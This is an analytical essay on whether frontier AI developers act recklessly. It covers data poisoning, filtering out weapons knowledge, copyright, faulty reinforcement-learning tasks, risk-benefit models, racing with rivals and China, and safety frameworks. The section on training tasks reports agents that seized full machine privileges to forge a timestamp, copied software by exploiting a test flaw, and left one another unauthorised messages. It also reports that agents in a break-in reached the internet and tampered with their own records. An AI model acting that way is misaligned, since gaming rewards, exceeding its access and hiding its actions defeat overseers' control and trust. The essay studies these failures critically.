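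An attacker also has to get the pages into the collection and past the filters, and monitoring software might stop an agent from running a strange program. Even so, developers can't say they were unaware of the problem, since Anthropic helped produce two of these studies. Poisoning is a plausible route to serious harm, but nobody has a good estimate of how likely it is to work on the developers' models.

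### Taking dangerous knowledge out

A developer could also remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered by software to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing on questions about such weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

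The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. When the researchers trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the models resisted relearning the subject much better than models with other safeguards did. This matters most for models whose weights are public, because anyone can retrain those to stop refusing. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

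An experiment by Anthropic the same year had a more modest result. Filtering reduced a small model's score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

It had no significant effect on the model's general knowledge or coding.

Filtering has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and most current models can search the web. A frontier model might also work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it needs to be useful to doctors. Filtering is even less promising against hacking, because a model that understands software well enough to fix security flaws also understands a lot about exploiting them.

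For biological weapons, though, filtering looks like the sort of precaution Learned Hand had in mind, because it costs little and could reduce the chance of an enormous loss. Some developers already do it. OpenAI, for example, filtered material on biological and other mass-casualty weapons out of the training data for gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. A developer would have a hard time justifying the release of a very capable model's weights without such filtering if it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon.

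### Taking it without consent

Most of the people who wrote the training text never agreed to its use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) points to a sharp rise from mid-2023 in the number of websites blocking AI companies' crawlers, as owners learned that the crawlers were collecting training data. Within a year, according to *Common Corpus*, restrictions covered 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, and the best-maintained sites were especially likely to impose them.

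Courts have disagreed about whether training on copyrighted work is legal. In the United States, this usually depends on whether the training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross Intelligence's use of Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool was not fair use.

Two judges in San Francisco were more favourable to developers that June. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies wasn't. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence. He thought training on books without permission would often be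 illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing books.

European courts split as well. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion isn't itself an unlawful copy of the pictures it was trained on. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics.

Privacy law raises a similar question about personal information. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a developer may be able to train on personal data without consent if its legitimate interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. In May 2025, an appeal court in Cologne accepted this kind of argument and refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court counted users' ability to object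 in Meta's favour.

A developer can train a decent model without any of this. The Common Pile is a collection of eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under an open licence, and models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of the same size from 2023. But those Llama models are three years behind the frontier, and a company that used only such text would probably fall behind its rivals.

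In the Anthropic case, Alsup found that the company knew the books were pirated. That was wrong, and the settlement was expensive. Some people will reasonably take this as a sign of how the company treats rules that get in its way, but it's weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because training a model on a pirated novel doesn't make it more dangerous than training it on a purchased copy.

### What developers have to disclose about data

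Two sets of rules require developers to describe their training data, and both respond largely to complaints about consent. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI offered to the public in the state. Developers must post a summary of where their data came from, roughly how much there is, when they collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted work, personal information or synthetic data.

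Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law just before it took effect, arguing that its choice of data is a trade secret and that the law unconstitutionally compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case went on. The trade-secret argument has some merit, since a good mix of data is a real advantage, but a company can comply with a fairly general summary.

The EU's template, published in July 2025, is more detailed. A developer must name its main public datasets, list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped by amount of content, and describe in general terms how it removes illegal material. OpenAI's summary for Astra follows this template, but it gives the amount of text as an open-ended range that includes both 11 trillion and 300 trillion tokens.

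Disclosure outside these forms can be even less detailed. In its model card for V4, DeepSeek divides its pre-training data into "public data" and "licensed data" and says it strictly follows the law. The Decoder noted that the technical report names no specific datasets or licence sources.

Summaries like these may help an author decide whether to sue. They are much less useful to someone worried about a catastrophe, who would want to know how well the filters catch weapons research and what the company does about poisoning. Both rules also apply only to models that a company offers to others. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for OpenAI's internal use, so neither rule would have required a summary of its data. Even a complete list of websites wouldn't have shown what was wrong with that model's training.

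### Training tasks are data too

In reinforcement learning, the company makes much of the data itself. A task typically consists of instructions, a simulated computer with some tools, and a program that scores the result. If any of these is faulty, the model can learn the wrong behavior.

In one common training method, the model attempts a task 16 times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the average. Suppose success scores 1 and failure 0. If eight attempts succeed honestly and one succeeds by cheating, the average is 0.56, and training strengthens the cheating along with eight examples of honest work. But if the task is accidentally impossible, every honest attempt fails. If one attempt then cheats and scores 1, the average is 0.06, and training strengthens only the cheating. An impossible task is therefore worse than useless, because it can only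 teach the model to cheat.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a very similar case. In training, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make its "updated" time read 22 April 2025, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had unlimited privileges on the machine, and used them to give itself full control. It then changed the time, and the scoring program rewarded it.

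In another task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing tool, copied the original and handed it in, and training reinforced that too. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack. Training had also reinforced the agents' habit of leaving one another unauthorised messages.

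The tests in July had a related fault. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 hacking tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) similarly found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. These tasks were part of a test, so they didn't teach the model to cheat, but they gave a model that already tended to cheat a strong reason to do so.

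Hurried work at scale makes such faults almost inevitable. Suppose a company makes 100,000 tasks, and the instructions, tools, simulated computer and scoring program each work 99% of the time. All four work in about 96% of tasks (0.99⁴), leaving nearly 4,000 faulty. OpenAI says it tries to fix broken tasks, but that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration errors and the size of its training runs make it hard to ensure every problem has a proper solution.

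If someone could check each task in half an hour, checking all 100,000 would take 25 people one year, a small expense compared with a frontier training run. But the only sure way to know that a hard task is possible may be to solve it. At eight hours per task, checking them all would take 400 people one year, and tasks get longer as models improve. A company in a hurry will be tempted to have other models write and check the tasks, which is faster, but the models checking the tasks may miss the same flaws as the models writing them.

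Another remedy, which takes fewer resources, is to reward a model for reporting that it can't finish a task within the rules. But the model may learn to give up on tasks that are merely difficult, and customers pay for persistence. OpenAI also points out that users sometimes want clever shortcuts, so it isn't always obvious which ones to penalize.

OpenAI has known about the general problem since at least 2016, when it published *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, about a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by hitting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has seen since then. It is more cautious about whether rewarded cheating caused the July attack, and in its shorter account says only that it "may have contributed". After the attack, the company said it would set misbehaviour thresholds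 for stopping training runs and filter out synthetic data that could teach bad behaviour.

### Which of these could be reckless?

Faulty tasks give critics their best argument about data. OpenAI makes the tasks itself, the mechanism is well understood, and the resulting behaviour resembles what the agents did to Hugging Face. The argument is weakest on whether OpenAI knew of the problem, because it discovered the rise in cheating by searching its records after the attack. Its conduct before July therefore looks more negligent than reckless on this point. Another run in which cheating rose and nobody stopped it would be much harder to defend.

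Failing to filter out weapons research could also be reckless if a company's own tests suggest that its model might help a novice and the company has no other good safeguard. The case that companies are reckless about poisoning lacks evidence that an attack would work at frontier scale, which the companies are better placed to gather than anyone else.

Copyright and privacy violations are wrongs, but they are separate from the risk of catastrophe. They can be deliberate, and the victims deserve compensation, but paying every author in the collection would barely change that risk. Using less data wouldn't reduce it much either. If a company cut its collection from 33 trillion tokens to 3 trillion, one person would still need 75,000 years to read it, and 250 poisoned documents would be just as hard to find by hand.

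## Whether benefits and rivalry justify the risk

A company that knowingly takes a large risk isn't reckless if it has a good enough reason. AI developers usually argue that the technology will do enormous good, that somebody less careful would build it anyway, and that the United States must build it before China does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes two of these arguments when he says that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but he ends the same sentence by saying that "building it too fast is reckless".

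A reason to build AI isn't necessarily a reason to build it at today's speed, as with the surgeon and the golf trip.

### What the benefits are worth

The argument from benefits has three premises:

1. Advanced AI will greatly improve people's lives.
2. More caution would delay those improvements.
3. The delay would cost people more than the extra safety is worth.

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. That timetable may be too optimistic, but it is plausible that AI will eventually save many lives. It is harder to judge how much risk those benefits justify.

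Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives a simple economic model. Suppose AI makes everyone richer at a rate of g per year, but each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. Jones, an economist at Stanford, puts a year of life at about $250,000 for an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the benefit is 10% and the expected loss is 6% (6 × 1%), so people should keep using it. At a 2% annual risk, the expected loss is 12%, and they should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

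People also get more cautious as they get richer, because another car matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Economists use γ to measure how quickly extra spending loses its value. If γ is 1 and the AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

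Jones also works out the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting, if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year:

| γ | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Unless γ is close to 1, the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on medicine extending lives. At γ = 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Longer lives justify more risk because they directly offset the risk of death, whereas extra wealth matters less as people get richer.

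Jones compares using AI with never using it, but acknowledges that waiting may be better while the risk is still falling. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, since it also prevents all future generations. In a 2025 follow-up, he concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk could be worthwhile even if future generations counted for nothing. An economist can therefore accept a substantial risk from AI and still support heavy spending to reduce it.

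### How long it is worth waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks the question about timing more directly. In his view, developing superintelligence is like having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive today is going to die anyway. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when:

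(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would drop to 33%.

The 97% figure sounds like a licence for haste, but it applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. If waiting makes the launch safer, the best choice is often to wait. Here are some of the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year | Safety work cuts the risk by 50% a year |
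|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 5% | Launch at once | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

Waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year. In Bostrom's model, that share is one in 40, or 2.5%, which is too high for short delays. He also cites 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of eight billion people. A short delay would therefore involve about a third of the deaths his model implies, so the best waiting times should be longer than the model suggests.

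About ten million people, or 0.13% of the world's population, would die during a two-month delay. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.13 percentage points. If superintelligence would have saved only a tenth of them, the threshold falls to 0.013 points. Holding back one model for two months probably wouldn't delay cures by a full two months, since medical researchers could keep using the models they already have.

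McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delay also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. Delay reduces the total risk only if AI accounts for a large enough share of it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also includes the risk from AI a company already has, which continues during a pause. If current models carried a 0.01% risk each month, a month's pause would have to cut the risk from later development by more than 0.01 percentage points to lower the total risk.

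Bostrom advises moving quickly towards very capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the system to study, so in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a little over a year. He considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Counting future generations would usually favour more caution, although Jones finds an exception if AI greatly lengthens people's lives.

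If the hopes for medicine are realistic, the benefits could justify developing AI even at a risk of several per cent. But they are a weak reason to skip a precaution that takes days or weeks. For example, a few more days of investigation before OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July 2026 would not have noticeably delayed any cure.

### The argument from rivals

Many people at AI companies would accept most of this and reply that the choice isn't theirs. If they slow down, a less careful company will take the lead. Their argument also has three premises:

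1. If this company doesn't build advanced AI, another will do so at about the same time.
2. This company is more careful than the others.
3. Its presence doesn't make the others so much more dangerous that its own care is wasted.

There is some evidence that holding back a model doesn't stop rivals from releasing theirs. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

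Whether the rest of the argument works depends on the numbers. Suppose a lone developer would build advanced AI with a 5% risk of disaster. A careful company that would run only a 2% risk then joins, with an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI matters. The race pushes the first developer to cut corners, and its risk rises to 7%. The average risk is now:

½ × 2% + ½ × 7% = 4.5%

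The careful company has made the world slightly safer. But if the race pushes its rival's risk to 9%, the average risk is 5.5%, and everyone would have been better off if the careful company had never entered. The break-even point is a rival risk of 8%.

Small changes to the example can reverse the answer. If the rival's risk goes to 7% but competition also raises the careful company's risk from 2% to 4%, the average is 5.5% again. If the careful company has only a one-in-five chance of winning, the average is 6%, even if its own risk stays at 2%.

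The assumption that only the winner matters also helps the newcomer a lot. In the summer of 2026, several companies had accidents within weeks of one another. If either company in the example can cause a disaster independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 6.9%, even if the race doesn't make the rival any more careless:

1 − (0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9%

In that case, joining reduces the risk only if it makes the rival safer. The rival's risk would have to fall from 5% to about 3% just to cancel the risk the newcomer adds.

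### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei (2026) believes that Anthropic does make its rivals safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls this a "Race to the Top". He uses the term to mean showing that careful practices are possible and putting companies that don't copy them at a disadvantage, rather than rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. For instance, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

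Companies have copied one another's policies. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies around then, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause. It's also easier to copy a policy than to follow it when a launch is late.

There is also evidence against this argument. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". OpenAI reportedly cut its safety testing from months to days in 2025 because of competition. Founders have also used this argument to start rival companies. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with advanced AI. Some of its staff left to start Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a more careful company, and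 Elon Musk presented xAI as a safer alternative in 2023. Each group may have been sincere, but together they turned a field with one clear leader into a race between several companies.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for safety. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report one recent example, a six-week delay to the pre-training of Anthropic's next model. That is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, though a modest one compared with the dangers Amodei describes.

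Nobody has measured whether Anthropic has made its rivals more careful or less, so the Race to the Top remains a reasonable hope with little evidence. It works only for a company that stays more careful than the others. If the careful company in the example lets its own risk rise to 5%, it has no advantage left to justify joining, so a developer can't use its rivals' carelessness as an excuse for becoming just as careless.

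### Does China leave no room for caution?

The argument about China partly applies the same reasoning to countries, but an American lead might matter even if AI causes no accidents. Amodei fears what an authoritarian state could do with powerful AI that works as intended. He therefore opposes a pause, though he thinks a coordinated slowdown could give companies more time without ending the US lead.

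How much room there is to slow down depends on how far behind China is. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time applies to both countries, a seven-month lead means the best American models can manage tasks almost four times as long as the best Chinese models can. Epoch AI's estimate is nearly a year old and doesn't include models that companies haven't released.

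With a seven-month lead, American companies could test a model for two extra months and still be five months ahead. They couldn't do this every time, since a two-month standstill for each of four models in a year would add up to eight months, more than the whole lead. In practice the loss would be smaller, because companies can do other research while they test. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American progress would probably slow them down a little.

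A lead can make caution easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a theoretical study of two rival states, treats each state's choice as a balance between its fear of catastrophe and its fear that the other will win. In this model, two nearly equal states may race even if both expect the race to end in ruin. A clear frontrunner that fears catastrophe may choose to pause because it is likely to win anyway. The United States seems closer to a clear frontrunner than an equal, though a lead of a few months may not feel very secure to the people responsible for defending it.

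Some commentators think any slowdown is a mistake. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who had posted repeatedly about the importance of winning. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make those irrelevant.

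The disagreement is partly about how bad a decisive Chinese lead would be. Suppose a precaution reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point but makes such a lead more likely. If the lead would be half as bad as a catastrophe, the precaution is worth taking as long as it raises the chance of that lead by less than two percentage points. If the lead would be only a tenth as bad, the limit rises to ten points.

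Rivalry with China is a good reason for the United States not to stop AI development on its own indefinitely. It is a much weaker reason to skip a few weeks of testing, and no reason to run hacking tests behind a weak barrier. A long slowdown would need an agreement with China, which Amodei also wants the US government to seek.

### Objections to slowing down

The best-known critic of Amodei's proposals is David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he told CBS News that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic". He also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, Sacks wrote that the audits and assessments Amodei wants are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that they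 don't suit the many small, customised models that businesses use.

Fixed compliance costs do burden small companies more. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 40% for one with sales of $50 million. Exempting small developers would solve most of the problem, provided the law sets the threshold at the right level. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's complaint that a draft bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. Dozens of models had already passed that mark by mid-2025, so he has a point. But some safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

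People on the left share the worry about capture but still want AI regulated. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design the rules. Karpf says much the same, and thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. These are good reasons for legislators to write the rules themselves, but they don't show that the companies' current risks are justified.

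Sacks doesn't object to companies slowing down by themselves. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. But he opposes suspending antitrust law so that they can "form a cartel", and he opposes replacing product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from faulty products, with an approval process. The EU is strengthening product liability, with strict rules for software from 9 December 2026. But liability is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

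Competitors also can't easily slow down together without legal cover, because antitrust law exists partly to stop them from agreeing to hold back products. Even so, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were also preparing to sell shares, and investors dislike delays. AI stocks fell in the days after the announcements.

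Eleven weeks later, Congress had passed no new law. A company that asks for binding rules has a better excuse for staying in the race than one that lobbies against them, because it is at least trying to end the race. But that excuse applies only to what competition forces the company to do.

A slowdown could also concentrate power. If companies delay public releases but keep using their best models internally, they will have abilities that nobody else has. A government that can block training runs can also use that power to favour its friends. These are serious objections to a badly designed slowdown, though a fast race could also concentrate power if the winner gets far enough ahead.

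Finally, a slowdown may be impossible to enforce. A government can find a data centre with 100,000 chips fairly easily, but seeing what a company does with a trained model is much harder. Training methods also improve. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. A cap on training computation would therefore delay more capable models, and governments would have to keep lowering it. These are problems for a worldwide ban, but one company can improve its own safeguards without enforcement.

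### Who can accept the risk for everyone else?

Unlike Bostrom's surgical patient, most of the eight billion people at risk haven't agreed to take the risk, and they would accept different levels of it. Suppose successful AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's method, an 80-year-old with nine years left should accept a risk of death of up to 69%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%.

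The acceptable risk also depends on wealth. In Jones's model, with γ = 2 and 10% growth, an average American should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%. The world's poor would therefore have more reason to want AI companies to hurry if everyone got richer at the same rate, as the model assumes. But it's far from clear that a farmer in Malawi will get the same share of AI's benefits as a shareholder in San Francisco, and without that share the farmer would take the same risk for very little.

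The people making the decision may also be unusually willing to take risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish people who value their own survival should rationally accept bigger risks than would be good for humanity. An executive who hopes for a much longer life and owns a lot of shares has more to gain than most people. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to executives, though it doesn't mean that they are selfish.

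Amodei agrees that society "must have a say" in how people use AI. People normally get that say through their governments, and the US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. Because American voters elected that government, its approach may count as a kind of consent from them, but most of the people at risk live in other countries. An international agreement would represent them better. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea.

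Polls suggest that most Americans would prefer more caution. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. That autumn, a survey for the Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, but Gallup does not, and its survey also found majority support for caution.

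Both surveys came before the accidents of summer 2026, so opinion may have changed since. Gallup's question mentioned that AI would develop more slowly but not that cures could come later, and people might answer differently if they thought a relative could die because of a delay. The answers are therefore weak evidence about how fast AI should develop, but better evidence against any claim that the public has already accepted the risk.

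## How company safety practices compare with reasonable care

Even a company that takes a large risk for a poor reason is reckless only if its precautions fall far short of those a reasonable developer would take. That is hard to judge in such a young industry. A court could look at what other developers do, what the company has promised, what outside experts recommend, or what precautions are standard in other dangerous industries.

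### Where the standard comes from

Courts usually start with industry custom when judging reasonable care, but they can require more. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper*, Learned Hand's 1932 ruling. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Without working radios, the captains had missed forecasts that would have sent them into shelter. Hand didn't accept common practice as an excuse, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". One company did supply radios, so the others could hardly claim that doing so was impractical.

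AI developers customarily publish a frontier safety framework. METR found twelve for its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve companies gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul or soon after, twenty companies had promised to publish a framework, so eight of the twenty hadn't kept their promise.

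A company's own promises are good evidence of what it thought was reasonable. They don't settle in court whether it took reasonable care, and they probably shouldn't, because companies could then best protect themselves by promising nothing. Expert standards are newer. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted, developers should define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their models haven't reached yet.

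Other dangerous industries set a higher bar, though none of them is a perfect match:

- **Aviation.** A manufacturer can't put a new airliner into service until a regulator has certified the design. Engineers must show that a failure that would destroy the plane is likely less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could show that for an AI model. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, but they can't try everything that people might ask a model to do. Certification isn't foolproof either. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.
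- **Nuclear power.** An operator needs a licence before it loads any fuel, and designers put the reactor inside a strong building in case everything else fails. AI developers could copy the habit of assuming that the first barrier will fail. But nobody can copy a reactor onto a hard drive, and its physics is much better understood than a model's behaviour. Strict rules may also have cost lives by making nuclear power expensive, since some countries burned more coal instead.
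- **Drug trials.** A company needs permission to give a new drug to its first volunteer, and an independent committee can recommend stopping a large trial early. The volunteers have agreed to take part, and most of the danger falls on them. Trials also take years. Anthropic supported a long laboratory study of whether its models help people with biology, but found that studies like this take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

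In each of these industries, somebody outside the company can refuse permission before the public is exposed. An AI developer can decide in advance which results would make it stop, although it can't appoint its own regulator.

### How a safety framework works

A frontier safety framework has four parts: a dangerous level of ability, a test for it, the safeguards a model needs at that level, and a condition for stopping if the safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. It covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and cybersecurity is one of the three areas it tracks.

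A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests with preset thresholds that indicate when a model may have reached a given capability level. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has reached that level or ask for a deeper investigation. A model at the High level needs safeguards against misuse before release. If it reaches High in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards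 would be.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level. After pausing some of Astra's training, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September 2026 and released the model two days later with stronger protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities, while acknowledging that this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

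This is roughly how a framework should work. However, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. It was still preparing the new version on 19 August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A company can more easily loosen a standard that it writes when it already has a model it wants to release. The 2025 framework also does not quantify how much risk may remain, requiring only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it.

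The framework also shows that OpenAI had recognized the danger of an incident like the Hugging Face break-in before it happened. In April 2025, OpenAI warned that a model with High cyber ability might get around "sandboxing or monitoring services", which would compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Its examples of possible safeguards, which it called illustrative, include limiting internet access and keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can edit. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents reached the internet and tampered with their records.

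### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and protects whistleblowers. They also sent nine companies a 35-question survey, and five answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, the machine learning researchers Sharon Li and David Krueger, and Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's AI governance programme. They graded against a fixed standard, and the institute averaged their grades.

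| Company | Overall (score) | December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
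| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not return the survey. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C means very little, because it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by only 0.02, and the Index's own text still lists it as a C+. The letter grades depend a lot on the institute's decision to round down. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, and xAI and DeepSeek would have passed with a D-.

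Critics can object that the publisher isn't neutral. The institute organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Its 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it filled in the institute's survey. The institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, told Axios in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that he wants governments to "immediately stop the creation" of superhuman autonomous systems. Two indicators out of 37 can't explain an F, but an organisation with these views may well choose strict graders. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the graders disagreed.

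The evidence is also limited because it comes mostly from what companies publish, and the institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Mistral and DeepSeek may do more than they disclose. The cut-off date also fell more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, which shows that a grade based on documents can reveal little about how well a company runs its tests.

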